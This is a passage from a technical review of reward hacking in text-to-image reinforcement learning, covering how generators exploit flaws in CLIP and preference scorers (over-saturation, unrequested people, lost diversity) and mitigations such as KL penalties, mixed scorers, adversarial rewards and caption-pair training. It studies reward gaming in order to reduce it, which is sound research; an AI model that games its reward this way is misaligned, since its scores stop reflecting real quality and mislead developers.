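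He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give a formal definition. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\tilde R$ the score used in training. The score is hackable if some generator that earns the highest possible average $\tilde R$ has a lower average $R$ than the reference model. They locate the cause in the best solution of KL-penalized training. If the first of two images scores higher than the second by $\Delta$, the odds of drawing the first over the second are

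$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)}=e^{\Delta/\beta}\;\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)}$$

Suppose two images are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the scorer gives the glossier one an extra 0.1. With $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal trained generator produces the glossier image about 7.4 times as often ($e^2$). Scoring another million images with the same scorer doesn't remove this bias and only makes it easier for the generator to learn. New human labels could reduce the bias if they cover the kind of image the generator now produces.

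### Faults in the scorers

In the caption tests by Su and colleagues, CLIP and the older preference scorers did little better than guessing when judging how objects are arranged. A generator trained on these scores therefore gains little by putting a cup on the side of the plate that the prompt specifies.

Alignment scores can also mark down detailed pictures. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), divide the information in an image $v$ into the part it shares with the text $t$, written $I(v;t)$, and everything else. They approximate the CLIP score as

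$$\mathrm{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

If a text has 10 units of information, a plain image with 20 units, 8 of them shared with the text, scores 0.57. A richer image with 40 units, 9 of them shared, scores only 0.45, although it covers the text better. The formula is a rough analogy and is not derived from how CLIP works, but measurements are consistent with it. When a language model enriched the prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326, while a visual appeal score rose from 6.56 to 6.78. Some of the fall may reflect worse matches to the original prompts, since rewriters often lose details of the request.

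Preference scorers tend to favor a single visual style. When Su and colleagues prompted a generator trained on HPSv3 for a flat vector logo on a white background, it produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that its reward model scored images with people higher, and the generator began to add people that nobody had requested. The generator also drifted toward an anime style whenever the prompt didn't ask for a photograph.

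Model judges also have gaps. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were for the same prompt, but only one had a structural flaw, such as a distorted object. If a judge scores the two images equally, the tie counts as half correct.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Prefers the clean image | Prefers the flawed image | Tie |
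|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward (model judge of quality and match) | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM (model judge of prompt match) | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

The detector and the two model judges often gave both images the same score. For example, the detector still classifies a bear with a misshapen paw as a bear. These scores rarely favor a flawed image, but they also do little to discourage a generator from producing one.

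### Scores that rise while images get worse

In three experiments, the score used in training improved and another measure declined:

| Model and training score | Training score | Other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore | 21.70 → 22.82 | human raters put image quality below the original model's |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, PickScore | 22.03 → 22.72 | GenEval colour accuracy, 0.80 → 0.74 |
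| Stable Diffusion 1.5 on long prompts, Denscore | 22.74 → 23.79 | FID, 19.63 → 24.28 (higher is worse) |

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the first result in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, and Ba and colleagues report the second. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) report the third in *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, comparing the same kind of training run after 1,250 and 3,750 steps. Denscore is their own preference scorer for long prompts.

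Training directly on CLIP produced the worst result in Ba and colleagues' experiments. The GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13, and even on prompts for a single object, the generator succeeded only 38% of the time.

A generator's score may keep rising while its images get worse. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPSv2 score was still climbing when the images became heavily over-saturated around step 160. Training on UnifiedReward also raised the UnifiedReward score quickly, while the images became unnaturally dark. *Pref-GRPO* attributes this to GRPO's standardization, which exaggerates tiny score differences within a group. Scores of 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.699 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5.

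Hong and colleagues tracked eight measures while training Janus-Pro-1B, a small model that generates images as tokens. Training on HPS raised HPS and visual appeal but lowered the scores for correct objects. Training on the detector or on ORM did the reverse. Every version produced duplicated limbs, distorted rackets or merged bodies, which fits the results on flawed images.

Yet all of these trained models beat the original on WISE, a separate benchmark. HPS training raised the original's realism score from 0.355 to 0.452 and its score for matching the prompt from 0.242 to 0.296. A generator that exploits a scorer can therefore still improve, particularly if it started out weak.

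### Loss of diversity

A generator can also raise its average score by producing the highest-scoring kind of image every time. *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) shows this in Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with ReFL, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. As the score rose, the faces became more alike and the same spots of light appeared in the backgrounds.

Policy entropy, the usual measure of randomness in reinforcement learning, does not detect this loss of variety in flow models. The noise schedule fixes the spread of the normal distribution that each denoising step draws from, so the entropy stays constant. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) found that training moves the centres of these distributions until most paths lead to the same kind of picture. Developers therefore have to measure variety in the finished images. Sorokin and colleagues use DinoDiversity, the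 average distance between images generated from one prompt, measured in the features of DINO, a vision model trained without captions.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty weakens the effect of a scorer's errors and its correct judgements equally. In the example with the glossy image, doubling $\beta$ to 0.1 lowers the odds from 7.4 to 2.7, but it lowers the odds just as much for an image that really is better by 0.1. Mao and colleagues found that adding the penalty when training Stable Diffusion 3 cut the final PickScore from 22.82 to 21.84, barely above the untrained model's 21.70. In a separate run, the penalty cut lettering accuracy from 0.91 to 0.80.

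He and colleagues reduce this drawback by penalizing only suspicious images. For each image, they compute the share of the batch it beats on the training score, then subtract the average share it beats on two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer. If the training score measures lettering, an image that beats 90% of the batch on lettering but only 20% and 40% on the other two gets a suspicion value of 0.6. They report that penalizing about a tenth of the images was enough to prevent hacking. They also periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the generator, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress. The filter fails where all three scorers share a bias. If they all favor glossy images, for example, a glossy image can beat most of the batch on all three and get a low suspicion value.

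Early stopping requires no extra computation, but it gives up any real improvement from further training. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* notes that it also leaves the cause of the hacking in place. The training score can't show when to stop. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, PickScore, used as the outside check, rose with the training reward at first, then stalled or declined.

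### Mixing scorers

Combining two scorers with different faults can limit how much a generator exploits either one. Hong and colleagues found that using HPS and the detector together gave steadier gains than using either alone, but the pictures were still over-saturated and the structural flaws remained, since neither scorer penalizes them reliably. The balance between scorers is also hard to set. When Mao and colleagues combined PickScore with a lettering reward, lettering accuracy stayed at 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the untrained model's score.

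Adding a scorer for the missing quality works better. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to refine a prompt for asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no". This scorer picked the clean image with an accuracy of 0.80. Adding it to HPS raised realism on WISE from 0.452 to 0.576 but lowered visual appeal from 0.612 to 0.547. Some of the lost appeal may have been the over-saturation that HPS rewards.

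*Pref-GRPO* compares images in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, which keeps the rewards in a group further apart. Comparing every pair among 16 images takes 120 judgements, while scoring them separately takes 16.

### Keeping the original model for the early steps

Sorokin and colleagues use the original model for the early denoising steps, because these determine the image's composition, and the trained model for the later steps. This preserves the original model's variety of layouts and poses.

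Ordinary ReFL models need many steps to improve a picture, which limits how late the handover can come. ImageReFL trains for a late one. It adds noise to a real photograph, has the generator denoise it, and raises the score of the result. The ordinary noise-prediction loss and a standard ReFL step in every fourth update keep the generator from overfitting. These are the results for SDXL trained on HPSv2.1, with 40 denoising steps:

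| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | DinoDiversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 0.153 | 45.3 |
| ReFL, original model for the first 20 steps | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 0.232 | 29.0 |
| ImageReFL, original model for the first 35 steps | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 0.212 | 31.7 |

In ImageReFL, the handover alone accounts for the gain in diversity, and the new training mainly improves quality. In a study across four set-ups, 20 participants found ImageReFL's images more varied than ReFL's in 69% to 77% of comparisons, and more attractive in three of the four set-ups. The method needs two sets of weights at generation time, and the scorer's faults can still affect the final steps.

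Other methods reward variety directly. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), DiverseGRPO clusters images by their CLIP features and gives a bonus to those in small clusters, which reportedly increases diversity by 13% to 18% at the same quality. An image with a unique defect might also land in a small cluster and receive the bonus. To guard against this, He and colleagues increase the advantage of varied images only if they already score well.

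### A reward trained against reference images

A frozen scorer has fixed weaknesses that the generator can keep exploiting. Mao and colleagues instead update the scorer during training. Their method, Adv-GRPO, uses high-quality reference images $x_r$ and trains the reward model $R_\phi$ to tell them from the generator's images $x_g$, by minimizing

$$L_{\mathrm{reward}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log R_\phi(x_r)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-R_\phi(x_g)\big)\big]$$

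The loss is low when the reward model scores reference images near 1 and generated images near 0. When PickScore is the reward model, it is updated only if the generated images score higher on average than the references, which Mao and colleagues take as a sign of hacking. If over-saturation had raised the generated images' scores, it lowers them after the update because it distinguishes those images from the references. A text reader can't be retrained this way, so for lettering they add a reward for CLIP similarity to a reference image.

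Adv-GRPO reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82, but twelve expert raters preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons. When the reward was for lettering, they preferred its aesthetics in 85.3%. The Adv-GRPO model trained on PickScore still lost to the original Stable Diffusion 3 on image quality, so some of the bias remained.

In another version, the reward model is a small classifier on top of DINO's features, applied to the whole image and to random patches. Raters preferred the trained generator's aesthetics to the original model's in 72.4% of comparisons. GenEval rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and lettering accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69, much lower than the 0.91 from training on lettering directly. The classifier never receives the prompt, so these gains in prompt-following must come indirectly, because the generator learns to make images that resemble ones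 that follow their prompts well.

The references came from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, so this method also depends on having a better model to imitate. As few as 200 references were enough, and raters preferred the results to those of ordinary fine-tuning in over 70% of comparisons on aesthetics and quality. The classifier might still learn to recognize Qwen-Image's style instead of quality in general, and the generator would then copy that style.

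### Splitting a score into two parts

Liu and colleagues found a way to separate taste from prompt-following inside an existing scorer. CLIP-type scorers turn the image into a vector $f(x)$ and the prompt into a vector $g(c)$, and the score is their dot product. The prompt vectors all lean in one common direction,

$$V=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g(c)]}{\|\mathbb{E}[g(c)]\|}$$

where the average runs over many prompts. Each prompt vector then splits into a part along $V$, with length $\eta_c = g(c)\cdot V$, and a remainder $g_\perp(c)$ at right angles to it:

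$$r(x,c)=\underbrace{f(x)\cdot g_\perp(c)}_{\text{depends on the text}}+\underbrace{\eta_c\, f(x)\cdot V}_{\text{nearly independent of it}}$$

The second part is almost the same for every prompt because $\eta_c$ varies little. In PickScore and Denscore, images that score high on this part have rich detail and orderly layouts, while low-scoring ones look dull and empty. Removing it raised PickScore's success rate at finding the right image for a caption among 5,000 images from 54.0% to 67.6%, and HPSv2's from 42.3% to 67.9%.

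The split also helps to explain why hacked images look alike. Averaged over prompts, $g_\perp(c)$ is zero, so the text-dependent parts push the generator in different directions that largely cancel. The push along $V$ is the same every time and accumulates. Liu and colleagues multiply it by a factor $\omega$ during training:

$$r_\omega(x,c)=f(x)\cdot g_\perp(c)+\omega\,\eta_c\,f(x)\cdot V$$

Of the values tested, $\omega = 0.3$ gave the best FID and was the only one that improved both the full score and its text-dependent part while FID stayed fairly stable. The method slows overfitting but does not stop it, since FID still rose from 19.63 to 24.28 at this setting.

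Su and colleagues later defined a similar split for any scorer, taking the text-independent part to be an image's average score over all prompts. For a CLIP-type scorer, this average is $f(x)\cdot V$ times a constant, so the two definitions differ only through the variation in $\eta_c$. They use caption pairs to change the scorer's training data instead of correcting the finished score.

Ba and colleagues train a separate scorer for each part. One measures how much of the text the image contains, and its score stops rising once the match is good enough, so extra detail isn't penalized. The other scores the image without the text. They used each scorer to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. In human comparisons, the model trained with the text scorer beat the original 56.2% of the time, and the model trained with the image scorer beat it 70.9% of the time. The text-independent part thus contains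 real preferences as well as exploitable ones, which is a reason to reduce its weight rather than remove it.

However, their scorers may have learned something simpler, and the text scorer may partly recognize which generator made a picture. In the training data, pictures made from enriched prompts by newer generators always rank above those in Pick-a-Pic, and the text scorer reproduced that ranking 100% of the time. On ordinary Pick-a-Pic pairs, it agreed with people 64.7% of the time, compared with 74.8% for PickScore.

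### Whether text-level feedback makes hacking harder

Training a scorer on caption pairs should make it harder for an image that ignores its prompt to score highly. As before, a score has an image part $a(x)$ and a matching part $m(x,c)$. The invented scores below, for the logo prompt, compare a scorer that is weak at matching with one that caption pairs have improved.

| Image | Image part | Matching part, weak scorer | Total | Matching part, improved scorer | Total |
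|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossy portrait | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Plain logo | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The portrait wins with the weak scorer but loses with the improved one. Generators trained on Su and colleagues' scorer lead on GenEval, which supports this, especially as their training prompts came from Pick-a-Pic and not from GenEval. The runs were short, with results reported at 50 iterations for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so they don't show what generators would exploit with longer training.

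But training on caption pairs doesn't constrain the part of the score that depends only on the image. Su and colleagues' derivation shows that adding any function of the image alone to the score leaves the loss on these pairs unchanged. During reinforcement learning, the scorer compares different images for the same prompt, so this part does affect the comparison. Of two correct logos, the glossier one still scores higher. An image can also match its caption despite over-saturation or extra fingers. ORM, which judges only the match with the prompt, tied on 149 of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs.

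The other objection is that both kinds of feedback may come from the same vision-language model. Qwen2.5-VL checks the caption pairs in BiDPO, and HPSv3 is a fine-tuned version of the same model. In Su and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL chose the wrong count in 29.5% of cases. Two signals with that error rate would both be wrong about 9% of the time if their errors were independent, but 29.5% of the time if they shared every error. In the second case, their agreement would be no evidence that a label is correct.

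There is little direct evidence for shared errors. Su and colleagues' captions came mostly from annotated datasets and computer-rendered scenes, so their success doesn't test for such errors. The PromptEcho experiments used one Qwen model both to write the captions and to score the images, and GenEval, which uses a separate detector, still showed clear gains. Sharing a model evidently doesn't prevent improvement, but nobody in these studies counted how often the two signals fail on the same images.

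### Judging a generator by its own training score

A higher score on the scorer that trained a generator shows that the optimization worked, but not whether the gain came from better images or from the scorer's errors. In the SDXL results, ReFL leads ImageReFL by more than two points on HPSv2.1, its training score, but trails on PickScore and ImageReward, which were left out of training. People found ImageReFL's images more attractive in 72.3% of comparisons, which puts the two methods in the same order as PickScore and ImageReward do.

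An outside scorer helps only if its errors differ from those of the scorer used in training. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) takes a rise in CLIPScore as evidence that its gains on GenEval were not reward hacking. The researchers had not kept the baseline's checkpoints, so they could not compare the images directly. A rise in CLIPScore makes a complete collapse unlikely, but CLIP is too weak on counting and position to confirm the gains in those skills. Choosing checkpoints with the same scorers used in the final test, as Xian and colleagues did with TPO, makes the test partly circular even when the scorers never enter the loss.

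Several scorers can also overrate the same model. In Ba and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on PickScore had the highest PickScore, aesthetic and ImageReward scores of all the versions, ahead even of the one trained on ImageReward. But its colours were distorted, and human raters preferred the images of the model trained on their combined scorer in 71.4% of comparisons.

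## What is gained and lost against standard RLHF

Standard RLHF trains a reward model on human judgements, then runs online reinforcement learning against it. Diffusion-DPO still uses human judgements, but it has no reward model and generates no new images during training. Training on caption pairs also removes the need for human judgements, and BiDPO's joint loss adds an image that matches the edited caption.

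| | Reward model with online reinforcement learning | Diffusion-DPO on human image pairs | Caption pairs alone | Joint caption-image loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | thousands to millions for the reward model, or no new ones with a public reward model | one choice per pair, with 851,293 pairs in Pick-a-Pic | none in the loss | none in the loss |
| Other models | the reward model, often with a vision-language judge | the generators that made the images | a language model that edits captions, and a source of images | a generator, an image editor, a detector and a vision-language model |
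| Main computing cost | making and scoring new images throughout training | training on stored images | training on stored images | building the dataset |
| Learns from its own fresh images | yes | no | no | no |
| New base model | keep the reward model, repeat the training and look for new failures | repeat the training on old images, or collect new choices | repeat the training with the same pairs | repeat the training with the same pairs |

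### Caption pairs against human choices

In the main TPO experiment, Diffusion-DPO was trained on artificial losing images, which probably weakened it. Xian and colleagues also compared their methods with models trained on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people chose the winning images. TDPO and TKTO used only the winning images from that dataset, with edited captions. DSPO, a related method, trains on the human-labelled pairs. The table gives win rates, in percent, against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5.

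| Training | Pick-a-Pic prompts: PickScore | CLIP | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PartiPrompts: PickScore | CLIP | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 70.2 | 61.2 | 84.2 | 76.4 | 64.3 | 54.7 | 85.7 | 71.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 71.6 | 58.8 | 70.2 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 55.5 | 66.5 | 62.2 |
| TDPO | 70.6 | 62.6 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 57.1 | 69.9 | 67.8 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 71.4 | 60.0 | 84.4 | 77.0 | 64.8 | 54.3 | 86.2 | 71.5 |
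| TKTO | 74.6 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 65.3 | 59.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 |
| DSPO | 73.6 | 61.8 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 87.5 | 71.8 |

The paper's abstract claims that both methods consistently outperform their original counterparts, which is nearly true of TDPO but not of TKTO. TDPO beats Diffusion-DPO in seven of the eight columns, and its one-point loss on PickScore could easily be chance with 500 prompts. TKTO beats Diffusion-KTO in only four columns. It loses on HPSv2 and ImageReward for both sets of prompts, and its HPSv2 deficits of 13 and 17 points are far too large to be chance.

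Plain fine-tuning also beats both TDPO and TKTO on HPSv2 and ImageReward. Xian and colleagues suggest that TKTO falls behind because it doesn't use the human preference information. But plain fine-tuning reaches 84.2% on HPSv2 without using the losing images either.

Differences in training may explain part of the gap. Xian and colleagues copied all the numbers from the DSPO paper except those in their own two rows, and they report no plain fine-tuning run of their own on these images. TDPO and TKTO lead most consistently on CLIP, where they beat every other method on both sets of prompts by 0.8 to 4.2 points. The advantage of caption pairs over human choices is therefore in how well the images match the text, though the smaller leads could be chance.

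### Reported compute

Xian and colleagues used two A100 GPUs but don't say for how long. Their supervised stage probably took most of the time, since it processed about 4.5 million images, while one pass through the caption pairs covers 100,000. However, each caption pair needs four noise predictions, because the generator and the reference model each process the image under both captions.

Training with BiDPO took 13 hours on four H100 GPUs, or 52 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to build the dataset. To build it, Liu and colleagues generated between 100,000 and 200,000 images, edited many of them and had a 72-billion-parameter model check the results. If generating an image took ten seconds on one GPU, 150,000 images would take about 420 GPU-hours, eight times as many as the training. A developer has to build the dataset only once and can then train several generators on it.

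Reported training compute for online reinforcement learning is much higher. Peng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context*, report 1,900 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning stage of UniAR, a model that generates images by predicting image tokens. That was about 6% of UniAR's total training compute. The two PromptEcho runs took roughly 3,200 and 6,400 GPU-hours. All three models are much larger than SDXL, and BiDPO trained only small add-on matrices, so these figures don't isolate the method's effect on compute.

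### Where the human judgement goes

A method with no human labels still relies on judgements about what an image shows and what a good image looks like. In TPO, Gemini's edits determine which captions count as false, and DALL-E 3's images serve as the standard for visual quality. In BiDPO, Qwen's descriptions determine which caption counts as true. Other companies paid to build these models, using human-written text and captions and usually human ratings as well. A developer who uses them doesn't need to hire annotators but inherits the models' errors and aesthetic biases.

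Standard RLHF can also do without new labels by using an existing reward model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generator trained with the public PickScore model to one trained with a reward model built on about five million new votes. The rest of the first-stage recipe was unchanged. According to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the version with the new votes beat the original generator in 64.2% of comparisons, and the PickScore version beat it in 58.1%. GPT-5.4 ranked them the other way round, at 56.1% and 61.1%, so whether the new votes improved on PickScore depends on the judge.

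The number of votes also has diminishing returns. Ban and colleagues repeated the training with reward models that had learned from fewer votes, again using Gemini as the judge:

| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate against the original generator |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 64.2% |

With 100,000 votes, training achieved about three quarters of the full gain over an even 50%. Each result comes from a single training run.

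People can also check a model's judgements with a small amount of labour. Ban and colleagues used a language model to decide which prompts call for strict adherence. Two of the authors labelled 400 prompts without seeing the model's answers, and they agreed with it on 89.5% of them.

### What image systems released in 2026 use

Several developers that published their methods in 2026 use online reinforcement learning with more than one reward. They train prompt-following by scoring generated images.

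For Alibaba's image generator, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe separate reward models for prompt match, aesthetics and portraits. For aesthetics, annotators gave each image a score from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two. The reward model assigns a probability to each score, and the reward is the average:

$$R(x,c)=\sum_{s=1}^{5}s\,p(s\mid x,c)$$

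If the reward model gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the reward is the expected score, 4.4. Xu and colleagues say that rewards trained on scores led to better images than rewards trained on choices, but they support this only with example images. The instructions also differed, since annotators who chose between images had to prioritize how well the images matched the prompt, while those who gave scores rated quality and fidelity.

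Reinforcement learning raised the model's Elo rating in a text-to-image arena from 1115 to 1193. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and a 78-point lead corresponds to winning about 61% of them.

*JoyAI-Image* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Flow-GRPO with one reward model for aesthetics and another for prompt match. Its benchmark results are for the finished model, so they don't show how much Flow-GRPO contributed. UniAR averages rewards from HPSv2, UnifiedReward, a text reader and an object detector over 16 new images per prompt. Its score on a text-rendering benchmark rose from 71.1 to 87.3 during reinforcement learning. Wujian Peng, the first author of the UniAR paper, was also a joint first author of BiDPO. The choice of reinforcement learning for UniAR isn't evidence against BiDPO, because BiDPO's loss requires a denoising error and UniAR predicts tokens.

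*Lens* (2026) describes DPO-style training as simpler and more stable than online reinforcement learning, because it doesn't maximize a reward during sampling. Its developers still chose reinforcement learning and scored the images against explicit criteria.

The most detailed comparison of rewards comes from Ban and colleagues, who work at Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard based on blind votes. They trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator. Their preference reward came from the Arena votes or PickScore. For prompt match, Gemini 3 Pro had turned 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answered them for each new image. A restraint check penalized unrequested additions, but only for prompts that called for strict adherence. These are win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev:

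| Rewards | Arena reward model, Gemini as judge | PickScore, Gemini as judge | Arena reward model, GPT-5.4 as judge | PickScore, GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| Preference, checklist and restraint check | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |

The checklist alone, which uses neither preference model, had a win rate of only 36.6% with Gemini as judge and 36.7% with GPT-5.4. Preference and prompt match were both necessary for a clear improvement. The win rates are somewhat inflated because Ban and colleagues chose the best of five checkpoints on the same prompts.

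The final trained version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1202 in live voting on the Arena leaderboard, compared with 1133 for the original. That gap corresponds to winning about 60% of head-to-head votes. The votes come from people, but they aren't independent of the training, because the reward model was trained on votes from the same site.

### Learning from fresh images

Suppose a generator is asked for three dogs, and in seven out of ten attempts it draws only two. Online reinforcement learning scores those attempts and makes them less likely. A caption pair built around another model's picture of three dogs trains the generator to treat "three" as a better fit for the picture than "four", but the pair never includes the generator's own mistake of drawing two.

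The update that Ban and colleagues use, DiffusionNFT, resembles ordinary fine-tuning on the generator's own images:

$$L=r\,\|v^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^--v\|^2$$

$$v^+=(1-\beta)v_{\mathrm{old}}+\beta v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+\beta)v_{\mathrm{old}}-\beta v_\theta$$

Here $v$ is the correct velocity for a noisy version of the image, $v_\theta$ is the current generator's prediction, and $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the prediction of the version that generated the image. The weight $r$ is near 1 for an image that scored well above the others for its prompt and near 0 for one that scored well below them. The parameter $\beta$ sets how far $v^+$ and $v^-$ move as the generator changes.

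For a good image, the first term pulls the prediction toward $v$. For a bad one, the second term pushes it away, but only as far as

$$v_\theta=v_{\mathrm{old}}+\frac{v_{\mathrm{old}}-v}{\beta}$$

where the second term is zero. Moving further raises the loss again. An uncapped caption-pair loss has no such stopping point.

Generating fresh images takes a lot of compute. Each update in these experiments used 24 images for each of 48 prompts, with ten denoising steps per image, for a total of 11,520 steps before the training update. With an average of 18 checklist questions per prompt, the judge may also have to answer about 21,000 questions. Training on fresh images also lets the generator learn to exploit errors in the scorers.

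One benefit is that a developer can look for the current model's mistakes and train against them. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their first trained model and found two recurring faults, garbled text and a drift toward photographs when the prompt asked for another style. They then trained a second model, giving it no positive preference reward for images with these faults. It was no better overall, winning 63.5% of comparisons with the Arena reward model and Gemini as judge. Averaging the two models' weights raised this to 66.0%. In live voting, the averaged model scored 1202 and the first model 1190, a difference within the margin of error.

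### Changing the base model

A reward model can be reused to train a later generator, but the rest of the recipe may need changes. Ban and colleagues applied the same Arena reward model to Ideogram 4, a stronger generator. With Gemini as the judge, the model trained on preference alone won only 26.6% of comparisons with the original, compared with 50.7% for FLUX.2-dev. Adding the checklist raised this to 40.1%, and adding the restraint check raised it to 55.3%. All these runs also needed a reward for readable text, because training had made the generator worse at rendering text.

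Xian and colleagues don't test their claim that human-labelled image pairs may lose value when the generator changes. Earlier results from Chen and colleagues partly support it, since the old Pick-a-Pic choices raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's preference scores but lowered its measured image quality.

Caption pairs have an advantage here because a caption's accuracy doesn't depend on which generator is being trained. The images still become outdated, though. BiDPO's original images come mostly from FLUX.1-dev, so they could teach SDXL to produce better images but might lower a stronger generator's quality toward that of FLUX.1-dev.

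### The comparison nobody has made

None of the studies discussed here compares caption pairs or a joint loss with online reinforcement learning on the same base model. TPO's baselines are fine-tuning and preference training on images, and the controlled BiDPO experiments change only the loss.

*Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) reports that a method trained on image pairs achieved results comparable to those of DDPO, an online method, with a tenth of the training images. A version without a reward model makes its pairs by masking parts of the encoded prompt. This comes close to training on preferences over prompts, since text helps to create the images, but the loss doesn't compare captions.

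A fair test would train the same generator both ways with equal total compute, including the compute used to make the data. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium would be a practical choice because BiDPO has already been run on it.

### Which signal suits which goal

Caption pairs are best suited to facts a caption can state, such as which objects are present, how many there are and where they are. Human choices between images may become less informative about these facts as generators improve. Xu and colleagues asked annotators comparing images to consider prompt match first, then distortion, then texture and beauty. They say that images from good generators usually pass the first two tests, so annotators choose based on texture and beauty. Caption pairs could supply some of the information about objects, counts and positions that these choices leave out.

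BiDPO raised SDXL's average HPSv2 score from 30.22 to 32.87, even though caption pairs contain almost no information about beauty. The likely reason is that Liu and colleagues trained SDXL on pictures from stronger models, which can improve its style even when the labels aren't based on beauty.

Safety requires a separate signal. A violent picture with an accurate caption counts as a correct match, so the loss trains the generator to draw it better. Developers would have to remove such pictures or add a safety score. The loss also cannot teach the generator personal taste, because a caption is equally true for someone who likes muted colours and someone who likes bright ones. That would require data on each person's choices.

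Caption pairs also do little to teach the generator restraint, which means leaving out things the prompt doesn't call for. If the prompt is for a plain white room and the generator adds a vase, the image still has the requested room and colour. A false caption that mentions a vase teaches the generator to associate the word with the object, but not to omit vases from other images. Scoring the generator's own images can penalize the addition directly. The penalty has to depend on the prompt, since an extra figure on an Impressionist country road may be welcome. When Ban and colleagues applied their restraint check to every prompt, the win rate fell from 64.2% to 60.5% with the Arena reward model and Gemini as judge.
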